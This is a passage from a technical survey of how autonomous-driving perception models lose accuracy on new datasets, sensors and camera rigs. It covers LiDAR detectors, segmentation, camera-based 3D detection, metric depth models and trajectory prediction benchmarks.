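| Lyft | 39.4 / 58.4 | 45.8 / 67.2 | 23.9 / 29.2 | 87.3 / 87.3 | 64.7 / 73.9 |
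| Waymo | 13.1 / 78.2 | 42.6 / 72.7 | 21.6 / 30.0 | 74.5 / 86.1 | 85.3 / 86.2 |

Using the true box sizes also helps detectors trained on the target dataset, so a fair comparison uses them for both source-trained and target-trained detectors. The average gap between the two then shrinks from 49 points to 16 across the eight transfers to or from KITTI, and from 26 to 15 across the other twelve. Box size can't explain the remaining gap of about 15 points in either group, even for nearby, unobstructed cars.

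The transfer from nuScenes to Waymo shows most clearly that car size explains only part of the gap. The average cars in the two datasets are similar in size, and boxes of those average sizes would have an IoU of 0.87. Yet the 48.6-point gap reported earlier fell only to 23.3 points when both detectors received true sizes, and resizing the training cars raised the nuScenes-trained detector's score only from 36.7 to 43.3. Between datasets recorded mostly in the US, resizing sometimes lowered the score, for example from 21.8 to 18.6 when a detector trained on Argoverse was tested on nuScenes.

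When nuScenes is the target, using true sizes narrows the gap only from 18.0 to 16.6 points, averaged over the four other sources. The 32-beam scanner used for nuScenes also limits the detector trained on nuScenes itself, which scored 17.1 in bird's-eye view at 30 to 50 metres, compared with 73.2 within 30 metres. Correcting a box doesn't help when too few points land on the car for the detector to find it.

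Distance has a similar effect on other target datasets. When its boxes were given their true sizes, the KITTI-trained detector reached 89% of the Waymo-trained detector's score within 30 metres and 86% between 30 and 50, but only 69% between 50 and 70. Wang and colleagues observe that losses generally grow with distance. Direct transfer from KITTI to Waymo is an exception. The detector scored 21.4 between 30 and 50 metres but only 14.0 within 30, where badly sized boxes lowered its score.

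PIXOR, the voxel-based detector, was more sensitive to point density than PointRCNN. When trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, it scored 9.8 in bird's-eye view, against 51.9 for PointRCNN. PointRCNN samples a fixed number of points from each scene, and when the researchers did the same for PIXOR, its score rose to 28.6. But this didn't help on every pair of datasets. PIXOR's score fell from 40.4 to 14.5 when it was trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI, and from 28.3 to 13.4 when it was trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo.

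In a further experiment in the supplement, a network could identify almost perfectly which dataset a car's points came from, whereas box sizes mainly separated KITTI from the rest. Size still caused more of the loss in KITTI transfers than point patterns did, so the difference that best identifies a dataset is not necessarily the main cause of the loss.

### Later tests of the size explanation

Soum-Fontez and colleagues repeated the comparison with four datasets and five broad object classes, using PointRCNN and a voxel-based version of CenterPoint. Their results partly agree with the size explanation, since Waymo-trained detectors generally transferred well to pedestrians but badly to vehicles of very different dimensions.

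Differences in average car size can't explain all the results. The average cars in the nuScenes and Waymo data would have an IoU of 0.95, yet a CenterPoint trained on nuScenes scored 0.9 mAP on Waymo, against 40.2 for the Waymo-trained reference. Transfer from ONCE to KITTI also worked much better than the reverse. The ONCE-trained CenterPoint scored 43.0 on KITTI, close to the reference of 47.4, but the KITTI-trained one scored 9.9 on ONCE, where the reference was 60.2. The overlap between the average cars is the same in both directions, so it can't account for this difference. Soum-Fontez and colleagues point to KITTI's front-only labels as well as its short cars, and the datasets' different class lists also affect the mAP averages.

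Neither type of network was clearly more robust. CenterPoint led PointRCNN by 41.6 to 31.9 mAP when both were trained on the target data, but that lead disappeared over the twelve transfers, where CenterPoint averaged 14.2 mAP and PointRCNN 14.9.

A more recent failure is even harder to explain by car size. Ma and colleagues trained CenterPoint on Argoverse 2, converted its classes to those of nuScenes and ran it on nuScenes without further training. It scored 3.6 mAP, although the nuScenes matching rule does not count a badly sized box as an error if its centre is right. Their own labelling pipeline, which learned from a few example images and no 3D boxes, scored 25.4 mAP on the same frames.

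Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the scanners. The two Argoverse 2 units turn half as fast as the single nuScenes scanner and have an effective range of 100 metres, compared with 70. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment also changed the cities and the labelling rules. The average covers 18 classes, and any class that Argoverse 2 doesn't label separately would score close to zero regardless of the scanner.

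Training on simulated data adds another difference between training and test data. *GeoPillars* (2026) reports seven detectors trained on data from CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested on 6,743 real nuScenes frames without adaptation. Their AP on nuScenes was between 3.67% and 12.20% of their AP in the simulator. The main failure was low recall, but at the IoU threshold of 0.7, a car detected with an inaccurate box also counts as missed. Testing at lower thresholds, as Wang and colleagues did, would distinguish these cars from the ones the detectors missed entirely.

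### Changing the sensors but not the country

An experiment that isolates the effect of the sensors has to keep the labelling rules and the traffic roughly constant. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, came close to this with two vehicles in Japan. Their robotaxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and several 16-beam units around it. Their bus is too large and boxy for a roof LiDAR to cover the road beside it, so it carries 40-beam and 64-beam units at the front, rear and front corners. The datasets from the two vehicles both cover urban and suburban areas and use the same five classes and labelling rules.

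A CenterPoint model trained on about 21,000 robotaxi frames scored 53.1 mAP zero-shot on the bus data, compared with 62.0 for one trained on the bus data. This 8.9-point gap is small compared with most gaps between public datasets. The score depends on the distance between predicted and true box centres, so box size had little effect on it.

Most of the loss was on one class, buses. Tanaka and colleagues also trained a detector on both datasets together, which averaged 64.5 on the bus data. The robotaxi-trained detector was within 5 points of it on cars, trucks and bicycles, and slightly ahead on pedestrians. On buses it scored 36.4 against 86.6, which accounts for about 10 of the 11.4 points between the two averages. The sensor layout may not be the only reason, since the robotaxi-trained detector may have seen too few buses in training. It scored only 49.7 on buses in its own data, and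 adding the other dataset raised that to 66.4.

The paper's remaining experiments use target data. Further training on 10% of the labelled bus data raised the score from 53.1 to 61.8. Training on unlabelled bus data, using boxes from a larger detector as labels, lowered the score slightly from 53.1 to 52.0. The generated boxes made the detector better on trucks and buses but worse on bicycles and pedestrians.

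A much lower sensor can also cause false pedestrian detections. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports zero-shot tests of four detectors trained on automotive data. Their mAP ranged from 48.4% for CenterPoint to 63.5% for VoxelNeXt, a newer voxel-based design. From the bicycle, poles and plants produced clusters of points that looked like standing people, and some detectors labelled many of them as pedestrians.

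Every detector scored 27.5 to 40.6 points higher on vehicles than on its weaker class of vulnerable road users. Detectors often score higher on cars than on bicycles in familiar data too, so not all of this gap is a transfer loss. Still, a test that covered only cars would have made the detectors look much safer than they were for the people most at risk in a collision.

### Segmentation on an unseen sensor

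Segmentation models don't predict boxes, so they lose accuracy for reasons other than errors in box size, including the scan pattern and the surroundings. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo without target data.

Their method changes what the network learns to predict. During training, they use the vehicle's recorded motion to align successive source scans and combine them into a denser model of the street. They remove moving objects from all scans except the current one, so that a passing car doesn't leave a trail. They also mark points along each laser's path as empty space, since the pulse could not otherwise have reached the surface behind. The network still receives an ordinary input, but has to predict the classes of the denser points and recognise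 the empty ones. In use, it drops the output for empty space and works as a normal segmenter.

The table gives mean IoU in percent, first for ordinary training and then for training on the combined scans.

| Trained on | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 61.1 / 58.3 | 36.4 / 34.5 | 36.3 / 36.0 |
| nuScenes | 48.7 / 47.2 | 69.7 / 70.9 | 45.0 / 52.5 |
| Waymo | 49.2 / 47.5 | 43.4 / 50.2 | 74.7 / 73.7 |

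The method improved transfer between nuScenes and Waymo by about 7 points in each direction. The example scans show fewer of the errors that the rings on the road had caused in the ordinary network. Transfers to and from KITTI became slightly worse.

Rist and colleagues suspect that the trouble with KITTI comes from its surroundings, since nuScenes and Waymo were recorded mainly in dense cities, whereas KITTI mixes city streets with highways and less populated areas. They doubt that the scan pattern is the cause, because all three scanners differ considerably from one another. KITTI is difficult to transfer from, however, but not especially difficult to transfer to. With ordinary training, the networks trained on nuScenes and Waymo trailed the KITTI-trained one on KITTI by only about 12 points, the smallest gaps in the table. The KITTI-trained network trailed by 33 points on nuScenes and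 38 on Waymo.

Rival methods that do alter the input give some reason to think the scan pattern still matters. DGLSS thins out the source scans during training to imitate sparser sensors. When trained on KITTI and tested on nuScenes, it scored 44.8, 8 points above the ordinary network in the table, though the comparison isn't exact because DGLSS uses a different network. UniFlow similarly removes beams during training.

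Pooling datasets sometimes helped. Adding KITTI to the Waymo training data raised the ordinary network's score on nuScenes from 43.4 to 52.7, more than the new training method had achieved with Waymo alone. Both results are zero-shot, because nuScenes was in neither training set.

The choice of classes affected the scores as much as the choice of method. When Rist and colleagues repeated the KITTI-to-nuScenes test with another published class list, which separates terrain from vegetation, the ordinary network's score fell from 36.4 to 28.3. They also used this list to compare their method with Complete & Label, a domain adaptation method that trains on unlabelled target scans. Complete & Label scored 31.6, while their own method scored 32.5 without target data. However, Complete & Label also scored lower on KITTI itself, at 50.2 against 64.8, so the networks were not equally strong to begin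 with.

Researchers need different scanners to record the same streets at the same time to determine how much of such a gap comes from the scanner. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) present such a dataset in *LightLoc++*, with 219 kilometres of driving recorded by synchronised 32-, 64- and 128-beam LiDARs on one vehicle. They use it for localisation, which means working out where a vehicle is from its scans. An earlier network pretrained on nuScenes had matched the best methods on a dataset with a similar LiDAR, but fell well behind on datasets with different LiDARs. With suitable labels, researchers could also use the recordings to measure how much of the performance loss in detectors and segmenters comes from the sensor.

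### The RoboSense challenge

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the 2025 RoboSense robotics competition, which included one task on unseen sensor positions and another on unseen types of robot. In the sensor placement task, teams built LiDAR detectors that had to work with new mounting positions without retraining. The organisers' baseline scored 60.5 mAP and the winner scored 78.4. The paper calls this an 18% relative improvement, but the gain is 18 points, or 30% in relative terms.

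Both scores come from detectors that never trained on the new positions. However, teams tuned their final systems while the leaderboard was open, so scores on the target data could have guided their choices. The ranking by mAP also doesn't reflect other weaknesses. The winner's average velocity error was 2.57 metres per second, more than four times the runner-up's, and its average heading error was 1.33 radians, or 76 degrees. A planner that relied on those headings would often have predicted the wrong direction of travel for a car.

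The cross-platform task was set up as domain adaptation. Teams could train on labelled scans from a car and unlabelled scans from a drone and a four-legged robot. The baseline combined a standard detector with ST3D++, a successor to the self-training method ST3D. On the four-legged robot, the winning team scored 58.54 mAP, the average of its AP for cars and pedestrians at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

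The size of the improvement is unclear because the baseline figures conflict. The results table lists the baseline at 45.07 mAP, but the baseline's class scores in that table average 47.07. Elsewhere the paper gives 45.07 as the baseline's car score on the drone and 28.53 as its car score on the four-legged robot. That second car score would make the baseline's overall average 35.0. The winner's lead could be 11.5, 13.5 or 23.5 points.

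The winning entry's car score fell from 64.17 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 25.36 at 0.7. It had target scans to train on, and Wang and colleagues had published their diagnosis five years earlier, but it still detected many more cars than it could box accurately.

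## Camera models on an unseen camera rig

On a new vehicle, a LiDAR detector still receives measured distances, but a camera detector has to estimate them from images taken with a different lens and from a different height and direction. It may recognise every car and still place them all at the wrong distance.

### The focal-length error

The formula that Wang and colleagues used to convert pixel heights into distances also shows what happens with a new lens. With a focal length of f pixels, an object of height H at distance Z spans h = f × H / Z pixels. Suppose a network has learned to convert pixel height into distance for a source camera with focal length f_source. On a target camera, the same object spans f_target × H / Z pixels, but the network still applies the source relation:

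Z_predicted = f_source × H / h = Z × f_source / f_target

The object's height cancels out, so every distance is wrong by the same factor.

Kuang and colleagues list a focal length of 1,250 pixels for most nuScenes cameras, whose images are 1,600 pixels wide, and 2,050 for Waymo's, whose images are 1,920 wide. For BEVDepth, one of the detectors they test, they shrink both to 704 pixels wide, which reduces the focal lengths to 550 and 752. A car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away is then 27.5 pixels tall in nuScenes and 37.6 in Waymo. From a height of 37.6 pixels, a network trained on nuScenes would estimate a distance of 22 metres, which is 8 metres too close. A network trained on Waymo would place the same car in nuScenes at 41 metres. Calculating with the full-size focal lengths would give 18 metres instead of 22, so a tester should calculate the ratio of focal lengths after all resizing.

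The nuScenes matching rule allows a position error of at most 4 metres. With the network's distance estimates 27% too short, no car more than 15 metres away can match, even if the network recognises all of them.

### Camera height, direction and overlap

Besides apparent size, a network can judge a car's distance from its vertical position in the image. On a flat road, the car's wheels touch the ground f × c / Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels, c is the camera's height and Z is the car's distance. A network that relies on this cue will also misjudge distance if the camera is higher or lower than the one it was trained on. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo et al., 2026) cites an experiment by van Dijk and de Croon in which a depth network relied mainly on an object's vertical position, not its apparent size.

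The next table gives the results of both formulas for a nuScenes-trained network and a car 30 metres away, with calibration values from Kuang and colleagues. Lyft has two rows because its vehicles carried two different sets of cameras.

| Test rig | Focal length at 704 pixels wide | Front camera height | Distance inferred from size | Distance inferred from ground contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 550 | 1.5 m | 30 m | 30 m |
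| Lyft, fleet 1 | 506 | 1.7 m | 33 m | 29 m |
| Lyft, fleet 2 | 403 | 1.65 m | 41 m | 37 m |
| Waymo | 752 | 2.1 m | 22 m | 16 m |

On Waymo, the longer focal length and the higher camera both make the car seem closer, while on Lyft their effects partly cancel. Real networks combine several cues, so these figures are more reliable for the direction of the error than for its size.

A small tilt can matter as much as a different lens. If a nuScenes camera points 1 degree below its assumed angle, everything in the resized image moves up by about 10 pixels. A car at 30 metres normally meets the road 27.5 pixels below the horizon, so a distance estimate based on that point would be 46 metres. If the camera points 1 degree above its assumed angle, the estimate would be 22 metres.

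Rigs also differ in how much their views overlap. Neighbouring cameras at the front and sides overlap by about 10 degrees in nuScenes, 5 in Waymo and 20 in Lyft's second fleet. A vehicle in the overlap appears in two images, and the detector has to merge the two views into one object. Waymo's five cameras also leave a gap behind the car, which a network trained to combine six views has to handle.

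A tester can look for these errors by pairing each predicted car with the labelled car in the same direction and plotting the ratio of predicted to true distance. A constant ratio close to f_source / f_target suggests a focal-length error, although a wrong camera height also gives a constant ratio. An unexpected tilt makes the ratio move further from 1 as distance increases.

### Giving the detector its calibration

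When Kuang and colleagues trained BEVDepth on nuScenes and tested it unchanged on Waymo, its score fell almost to zero, even though BEVDepth has a small module that takes the camera calibration as input. The cameras in a single dataset hardly vary, so the module probably had little chance to learn how to use the calibration.

CoIn3D calculates four maps from each camera's calibration and feeds them to the detector. The inverse focal map contains 1/f² at every pixel, where f is the focal length. CoIn3D multiplies the image features by this map, which is meant to compensate for objects covering four times as many pixels when the focal length doubles. The ground depth map gives the distance at which each pixel's line of sight would meet a flat road. The ground gradient map shows how quickly that distance changes from one image row to the next, which depends on the camera's height.

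The ray map describes each pixel's line of sight with six numbers. Three give the line's direction relative to the vehicle, and three give the cross product of the camera's position with that direction. Together they fix the line in space, so the detector can relate pixels from different cameras.

CoIn3D also creates synthetic training views, because the detector learns little from the maps if the cameras never change. It combines LiDAR scans into surfaces for the background and for each labelled object, then colours the scene from the camera images and renders it through randomly chosen virtual cameras. Their focal lengths range from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original and their heights from 1.5 to 2.2 metres, with up to 2 degrees of tilt and 20 degrees of sideways rotation. About half of the training images are synthetic.

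These ranges require no target images, but they cover the test rigs well. A starting focal length of 550 pixels can vary between 385 and 770, which covers the focal lengths of both Lyft fleets and Waymo. The front camera heights of all three datasets also fall within the height range. The results therefore give little evidence about vehicles outside these ranges, such as a truck with cameras 3 metres above the road.

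The table compares CoIn3D with other methods, all using BEVDepth and scored in mAP. CAM-Convs feeds camera parameters to the network as extra image channels. DG-BEV, PD-BEV and UDGA-BEV make the network predict depth for an imaginary camera with a fixed focal length, then rescale the prediction for the real camera. PD-BEV and UDGA-BEV also train the network to produce consistent features or depths.

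| Method | nuScenes to Waymo | nuScenes to Lyft | Waymo to nuScenes | Lyft to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 0.040 | 0.112 | 0.032 | 0.102 |
| CAM-Convs | 0.045 | 0.145 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| DG-BEV | 0.297 | 0.287 | 0.303 | 0.268 |
| PD-BEV | not reported | 0.304 | not reported | 0.263 |
| UDGA-BEV | 0.349 | 0.324 | 0.326 | 0.281 |
| CoIn3D | 0.381 | 0.375 | 0.349 | 0.303 |
| Target-trained reference | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
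| Share of the gap closed by CoIn3D | 67% | 54% | 72% | 54% |

All three methods that rescale depth recovered much of the loss, as one would expect if focal length caused most of it. Methods that adjust the images did less well. UniDrive, which warps images to imitate a common set of cameras, scored 0.144 on Waymo after training on nuScenes. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to distortion from warping.

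CoIn3D also works with detectors that don't predict depth for each pixel, but the benefit varies. When the detectors were trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft, it raised PETR's score from 0.013 to 0.332 and BEVFormer's only from 0.149 to 0.237.

The exact formula for NDS*, Kuang and colleagues' main measure, is

NDS* = [3 × mAP + (1 − position error) + (1 − size error) + (1 − heading error)] / 6

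Errors above 1 count as 1. On direct transfer from nuScenes to Waymo, the position error was 1.303 metres, the size error 0.265 and the heading error 0.790 radians, so NDS* is (0.120 + 0 + 0.735 + 0.210) / 6, or 0.178. Finding vehicles contributed only 0.020 of this. The rest came from the sizes and headings of the few detections that matched, so NDS* makes a near-total failure look milder.

### Which parts of CoIn3D help

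The ablation removes parts of the method and repeats the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo.

| Version | mAP | NDS* |
|---|---|---|
| Original BEVDepth | 0.040 | 0.178 |
| Synthetic views, no calibration input | 0.041 | 0.224 |
| Synthetic views with BEVDepth's own calibration module | 0.190 | 0.347 |
| All four maps, no synthetic views | 0.215 | 0.358 |
| Synthetic views and inverse focal map | 0.332 | 0.462 |
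| As above, with ground depth map | 0.365 | 0.498 |
| As above, with ground gradient map | 0.375 | 0.506 |
| As above, with ray map (complete method) | 0.381 | 0.513 |

Synthetic views alone barely changed mAP. In these views, cars at the same distance appear in different pixel sizes, but without calibration the network can't determine which lens produced which size. Adding the inverse focal map to the synthetic views raised mAP by 0.291, out of the 0.340 gained from all four maps. Adding this map first inflates its share somewhat, because its gain includes the effect of any information it has in common with the other maps.

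Kuang and colleagues ran all these comparisons with Waymo as the target, so Waymo scores may have influenced the final design. This is less of a concern for the Lyft results, where CoIn3D also beat its rivals.

In another experiment, Kuang and colleagues isolated the effect of the rig from other differences between datasets by rendering nuScenes scenes through a copy of Waymo's rig. A reference detector trained on these images scored 0.436 mAP, while one trained on views from the nuScenes rig scored 0.126. The change of rig alone lowered the score by 71%. CoIn3D scored 0.401, which closes 89% of the gap.

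On real Waymo images, CoIn3D remained 0.171 below the reference, while on the rendered images it was 0.035 below. Much of the remaining loss on Waymo probably comes from factors other than the rig, such as traffic, image appearance and labelling. However, the rendered test favours CoIn3D because the same rendering process produced its synthetic training views.

The ground maps assume a flat road, which could be a weakness on hills. On the six Waymo sequences with the largest changes in elevation, 16 to 22 metres, nuScenes-trained CoIn3D scored 0.516 mAP, above its overall score. The Waymo-trained version also did better there than overall, at 0.638, so these sequences were easier for other reasons. Slopes didn't cause a severe drop in accuracy, but six sequences are too few to measure a smaller effect.

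### The same scenes through 14 rigs

Bader and colleagues, from Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, studied many more rigs in the CARLA simulator. They recorded the movements of all vehicles once, then replayed them for each of 14 rigs. Six rigs form a controlled family. The base rig has eight cameras on an SUV, each with a 65-degree field of view, and the other five change the cameras' rotation, position, field of view or number. The remaining eight are more varied and include a rig of four 120-degree cameras on a sports car, as well as rigs on a fire engine and a heavy goods vehicle.

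Four detectors (BEVDet, a camera-only BEVFusion, Fast-BEV and PETR) were trained on one rig at a time and tested on the others. As before, each relative loss is the drop in mAP divided by the detector's mAP on its training rig.

BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely when tested at a field of view that was missing from their training data. All images are 1,280 pixels wide, so the focal length is 1,005 pixels for a 65-degree view and 640 pixels for a 90-degree view. The focal-length formula predicts that a network trained on 65-degree images would place a car 30 metres away at 47 metres in a 90-degree image. In a 120-degree image, it would place the car at 82 metres, beyond the benchmark's 80-metre labelling range.

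Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on scenes divided among six rigs, using the same total amount of data as for one rig. On three unseen rigs, it scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower than detectors trained on those rigs. It did better than the average detector transferred from a single rig, but worse than the best one.

### Can calibration predict the loss?

Bader and colleagues also propose a rig distance, which estimates how hard a transfer will be from calibration alone. It assigns a cost to each pair of cameras from rigs A and B:

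cost = λt × distance between positions + λr × angle between directions + λf × difference in field of view

An algorithm then matches cameras across the rigs so that the total cost is as low as possible. The rig distance combines the average cost of the matched pairs with a penalty for different camera counts:

rig distance = α × average cost + (1 − α) × |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B)

N_A and N_B are the numbers of cameras. Bader and colleagues fitted the weights for each detector to its losses within the controlled family, along with a factor K that converts rig distance into predicted relative loss. They then tested how well the distance predicted the order of transfers between the varied rigs, which they had not used for fitting. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order matched the real one exactly, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

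| Detector | Average mAP on its own rig | Rank correlation on unseen rigs (95% interval) | Without field of view | Without camera position | Weights fitted to all detectors together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.155 | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.79) | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| BEVFusion | 0.163 | 0.73 (0.65 to 0.80) | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PETR | 0.149 | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.85) | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.090 | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

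For three detectors, the rig distance gives a ranking that a developer could use to choose which of several planned vehicles to test first.

Bader and colleagues conclude from the fitted weights that camera position matters most. For BEVDet, the weight for position is 2.43, compared with 0.23 for field of view. But these weights multiply quantities in different units, with positions in metres and fields of view apparently in degrees. Moving every BEVDet camera by half a metre gives a predicted loss of 19%. Widening every camera from 65 to 90 degrees gives

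0.232 × 0.679 × 0.227 × 25 = 0.89

or 89%, where the first two numbers are K and α. The table also contradicts a general ranking of position over field of view. Removing field of view from the formula more than halves the correlation for BEVDet and BEVFusion, while removing position hardly affects it. PETR shows the opposite pattern.

Fast-BEV's low correlation seems to come from a failed fit. All three of its cost weights were exactly 1.000, so field of view, which is measured in degrees, outweighed the other terms. Removing that term raised the correlation to 0.68, and using weights fitted to all four detectors instead raised it to 0.59. Fast-BEV's losses therefore depend on rig geometry to some extent.

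The detectors scored poorly even on their own rigs, with scores averaged over nine classes, including traffic lights and signs. They were trained on at most 4,800 frames. A stronger detector might rely on different cues and lose more or less on a new rig. CARLA's images also lack the lens distortion and colour differences of real cameras. For these reasons, the benchmark's percentages are not a reliable forecast of the loss on a real vehicle. The benchmark is still good evidence that a change in geometry alone can cause a collapse, and Kuang and colleagues' test with rendered nuScenes scenes supports this with a much stronger detector.

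### Depth models trained on many cameras

The detectors in these experiments usually learned from a single rig, whereas metric depth models train on many datasets with different cameras. These models estimate the distance in metres at every pixel of a single image, and their developers generally want them to work zero-shot on any camera.

Jiang and colleagues group 11 recent models by how they use focal length. Metric3D-v2 predicts depth for an imaginary camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, then multiplies the result by the real camera's focal length in pixels divided by 1,000. Depth Pro uses a similar conversion based on image width. In both, a 10% error in focal length causes roughly a 10% error in distance. DepthVLM instead resizes the image so that the focal length becomes 1,000 pixels.

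UniDepthV2 and UniK3D take each pixel's viewing direction as an input, much as CoIn3D does. MoGe-2 and MoGe-3 predict a 3D shape and adjust it until its points line up with the image pixels, while a separate part of the network predicts the overall scale. Most of these models can estimate the focal length from the image if it isn't supplied. But *UniDAC* (2026) finds that existing models of this type perform poorly on very wide-angle images, so a result from ordinary front cameras may not hold for fisheye cameras.

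Training data can also teach a model how focal length and distance are related. *FoundationGeo* (2026) rendered the same synthetic scenes and camera paths once with a fixed focal length and once with many. Models fine-tuned on the varied set transferred better to other datasets. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) also describes gaps in the focal lengths covered by training data as a key bottleneck.

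### Zero-shot depth on driving data

The usual accuracy measure for depth, δ1, is the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The table shows results from *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026). In each cell, the first number is the score with the true focal length and the second is the score with the model's own estimate. The last two columns show scores after rescaling each prediction to fit the true depths.

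| Model | KITTI | nuScenes | KITTI, rescaled | nuScenes, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro 2 | 98.2 / 87.9 | 90.9 / 87.7 | 98.4 | 90.1 |
| UniK3D | 98.0 / 97.0 | 92.4 / 92.1 | 98.2 | 92.7 |
| UniDepthV2 | 97.4 / 97.6 | 92.2 / 91.9 | 97.9 | 92.5 |
| FoundationGeo | 96.3 / 96.7 | 87.2 / 79.7 | 98.3 | 89.2 |
| MoGe-3 | 94.2 / 56.0 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 98.2 | 90.2 |
| MoGe-2 | 91.5 / 42.7 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 98.0 | 89.4 |
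| Depth Pro | 84.8 / 82.7 | 56.5 / 60.5 | 97.4 | 87.1 |

A car's developer normally knows the focal length of its cameras, so the first number in each cell is usually the relevant one. The best models transfer well when given the focal length. However, δ1 is a lenient measure, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a detector using these depths would place its boxes accurately. For a car 30 metres away, δ1 accepts any distance from 24 to 37.5 metres, whereas the nuScenes detection rule allows an error of only 4 metres. Depth Pro 2's average relative error on nuScenes is 11.5%, or about 3.5 metres at that distance.

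Jiang and colleagues also count how often a model fails on a whole image, meaning that fewer than half of the pixels are within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. On DDAD, a driving dataset with cameras all around the car, supplying the true focal length reduced UniDepthV2's failure rate from 13.8% to 0.9% and MoGe-2's from 19.6% to 1.1%. Depth Pro still failed on 55.4% of images, typically predicting distances about 31% too short, so the correct focal length doesn't help enough if the network misjudges the scene's scale for another reason.

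### Unseen datasets, familiar kinds of data

These depth models may not have trained on the test dataset, but many have trained on similar driving data. Depth Pro 2's 19 training datasets include 922,894 frames from Waymo and several synthetic street datasets. One of the synthetic datasets, Virtual KITTI 2, recreates KITTI scenes in simulation at the same image size. KITTI is still unseen for Depth Pro 2, but its streets and viewpoint are not entirely new to the model. nuScenes is probably the better test because the training datasets include no synthetic copy of it.

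The listed training data also differ between models in the same comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that Metric3D-v2, DepthVLM and three other models were trained on DDAD, so these models' DDAD results are not zero-shot. The listed training data for the six older models in the table include neither KITTI nor DDAD. Most of the models also start from image encoders pretrained on large web collections, where overlap with public driving data is harder to rule out.

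Even a genuine zero-shot score can depend heavily on how the tester prepares the images. Using its own focal-length estimate, Depth Pro scored 82.7 on KITTI in Hu and colleagues' test but 38.3 in Jiang and colleagues'. MetricAnything, another depth model, scored 5.7 in Hu and colleagues' test when given the true focal length, while both of its versions scored at least 96.3 in Jiang and colleagues' test under the same condition. Rescaling raised the 5.7 to 97.3, so the low score came almost entirely from a wrong scale. A mistake in passing the focal length or image width to the model could cause a wrong scale, though neither paper explains the difference.

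Published scores can also be hard to reproduce. Jiang and colleagues ran the released version of MoGe-3 on KITTI without the true focal length and obtained 55.3, while the MoGe-3 paper reports 85.1. The model's developers confirmed the discrepancy and recommended using results from the released version.

### When the score already contains the true scale

Some papers rescale each prediction using the true depths before scoring it. The resulting score measures whether the model has captured the shape of the scene, but it excludes the focal-length error. On KITTI, MoGe-2 scored 42.7 with its own focal-length estimate and 98.0 after rescaling. The rescaled score alone does not show that most of the distances were unusable.

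Error scores also depend on how the predicted depths are rescaled. *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (2026) compares two common methods on KITTI. Median scaling multiplies all predicted depths in an image by one number. Least-squares alignment fits both a multiplier and an offset to the inverse depths. The extra parameter gives lower errors for the same predictions, so scores from the two methods are not comparable.

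*DrivingDepth* (2026) rescales the predictions of competing single-image models before comparing them on nuScenes and DDAD, so those scores don't measure zero-shot metric depth. *SurroundNEXO* (2026) compares models on five driving datasets and marks which ones it aligned and which it fine-tuned on its own training data.

A useful report gives scores before and after rescaling, along with the average scale error and how much it varies between images. One known length could correct the scale if the error is similar in every image, but not if it varies from image to image. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 95% of the failed images on KITTI had the right shape but the wrong scale. On DDAD only 52% did, so correcting the scale would still leave many images with errors in the relative distances between objects.

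## Trajectory predictors on an unseen dataset

Trajectory predictors work from tracks and maps, so a new camera or scanner affects them less directly than it affects a detector. Their first problem on a new dataset is that the task changes, because datasets differ in how much history a model receives, how far ahead it must predict and which road users count towards the score. Two research groups converted Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion to common settings in different ways and reached apparently opposite conclusions about which is better to train on.

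### Matching the prediction tasks

The table lists the original settings of three datasets and the common settings that each group chose.

| Setting | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo Open Motion | Feng and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed history | 2 s | 5 s | 1.1 s | 2 s | 5 s |
| Predicted future | 6 s | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s | 4.1 s |
| Map | Points about 1 m apart | Points 0.2 to 2 m apart | Points about 0.5 m apart, no lane boundaries in junctions | Points 0.5 m apart | Lane centres and crossings only |
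| Road users scored | Vehicles | One per scene | Up to eight per scene, sometimes the recording car | Vehicles that the dataset marks for prediction | One per scene, never the recording car |

Prediction error depends heavily on the prediction horizon, so errors over different horizons are not comparable. For example, if a model predicts that a car will hold its speed, but the car brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the prediction is off by t²/2 metres after t seconds. That is 4.5 metres after 3 seconds, 8.4 after 4.1, 18 after 6 and 32 after 8.

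The length of the history determines how much information the model has about a car's motion. Five seconds may show the car slowing down and drifting towards a turning lane, while one second shows little more than its current speed and heading. A network may also fail on a short history because it was never trained on one that short.

Both groups use ten positions per second. nuScenes has labels for only two frames per second, so most of its positions at that rate must be interpolated, which can make its tracks look smoother than measured ones.

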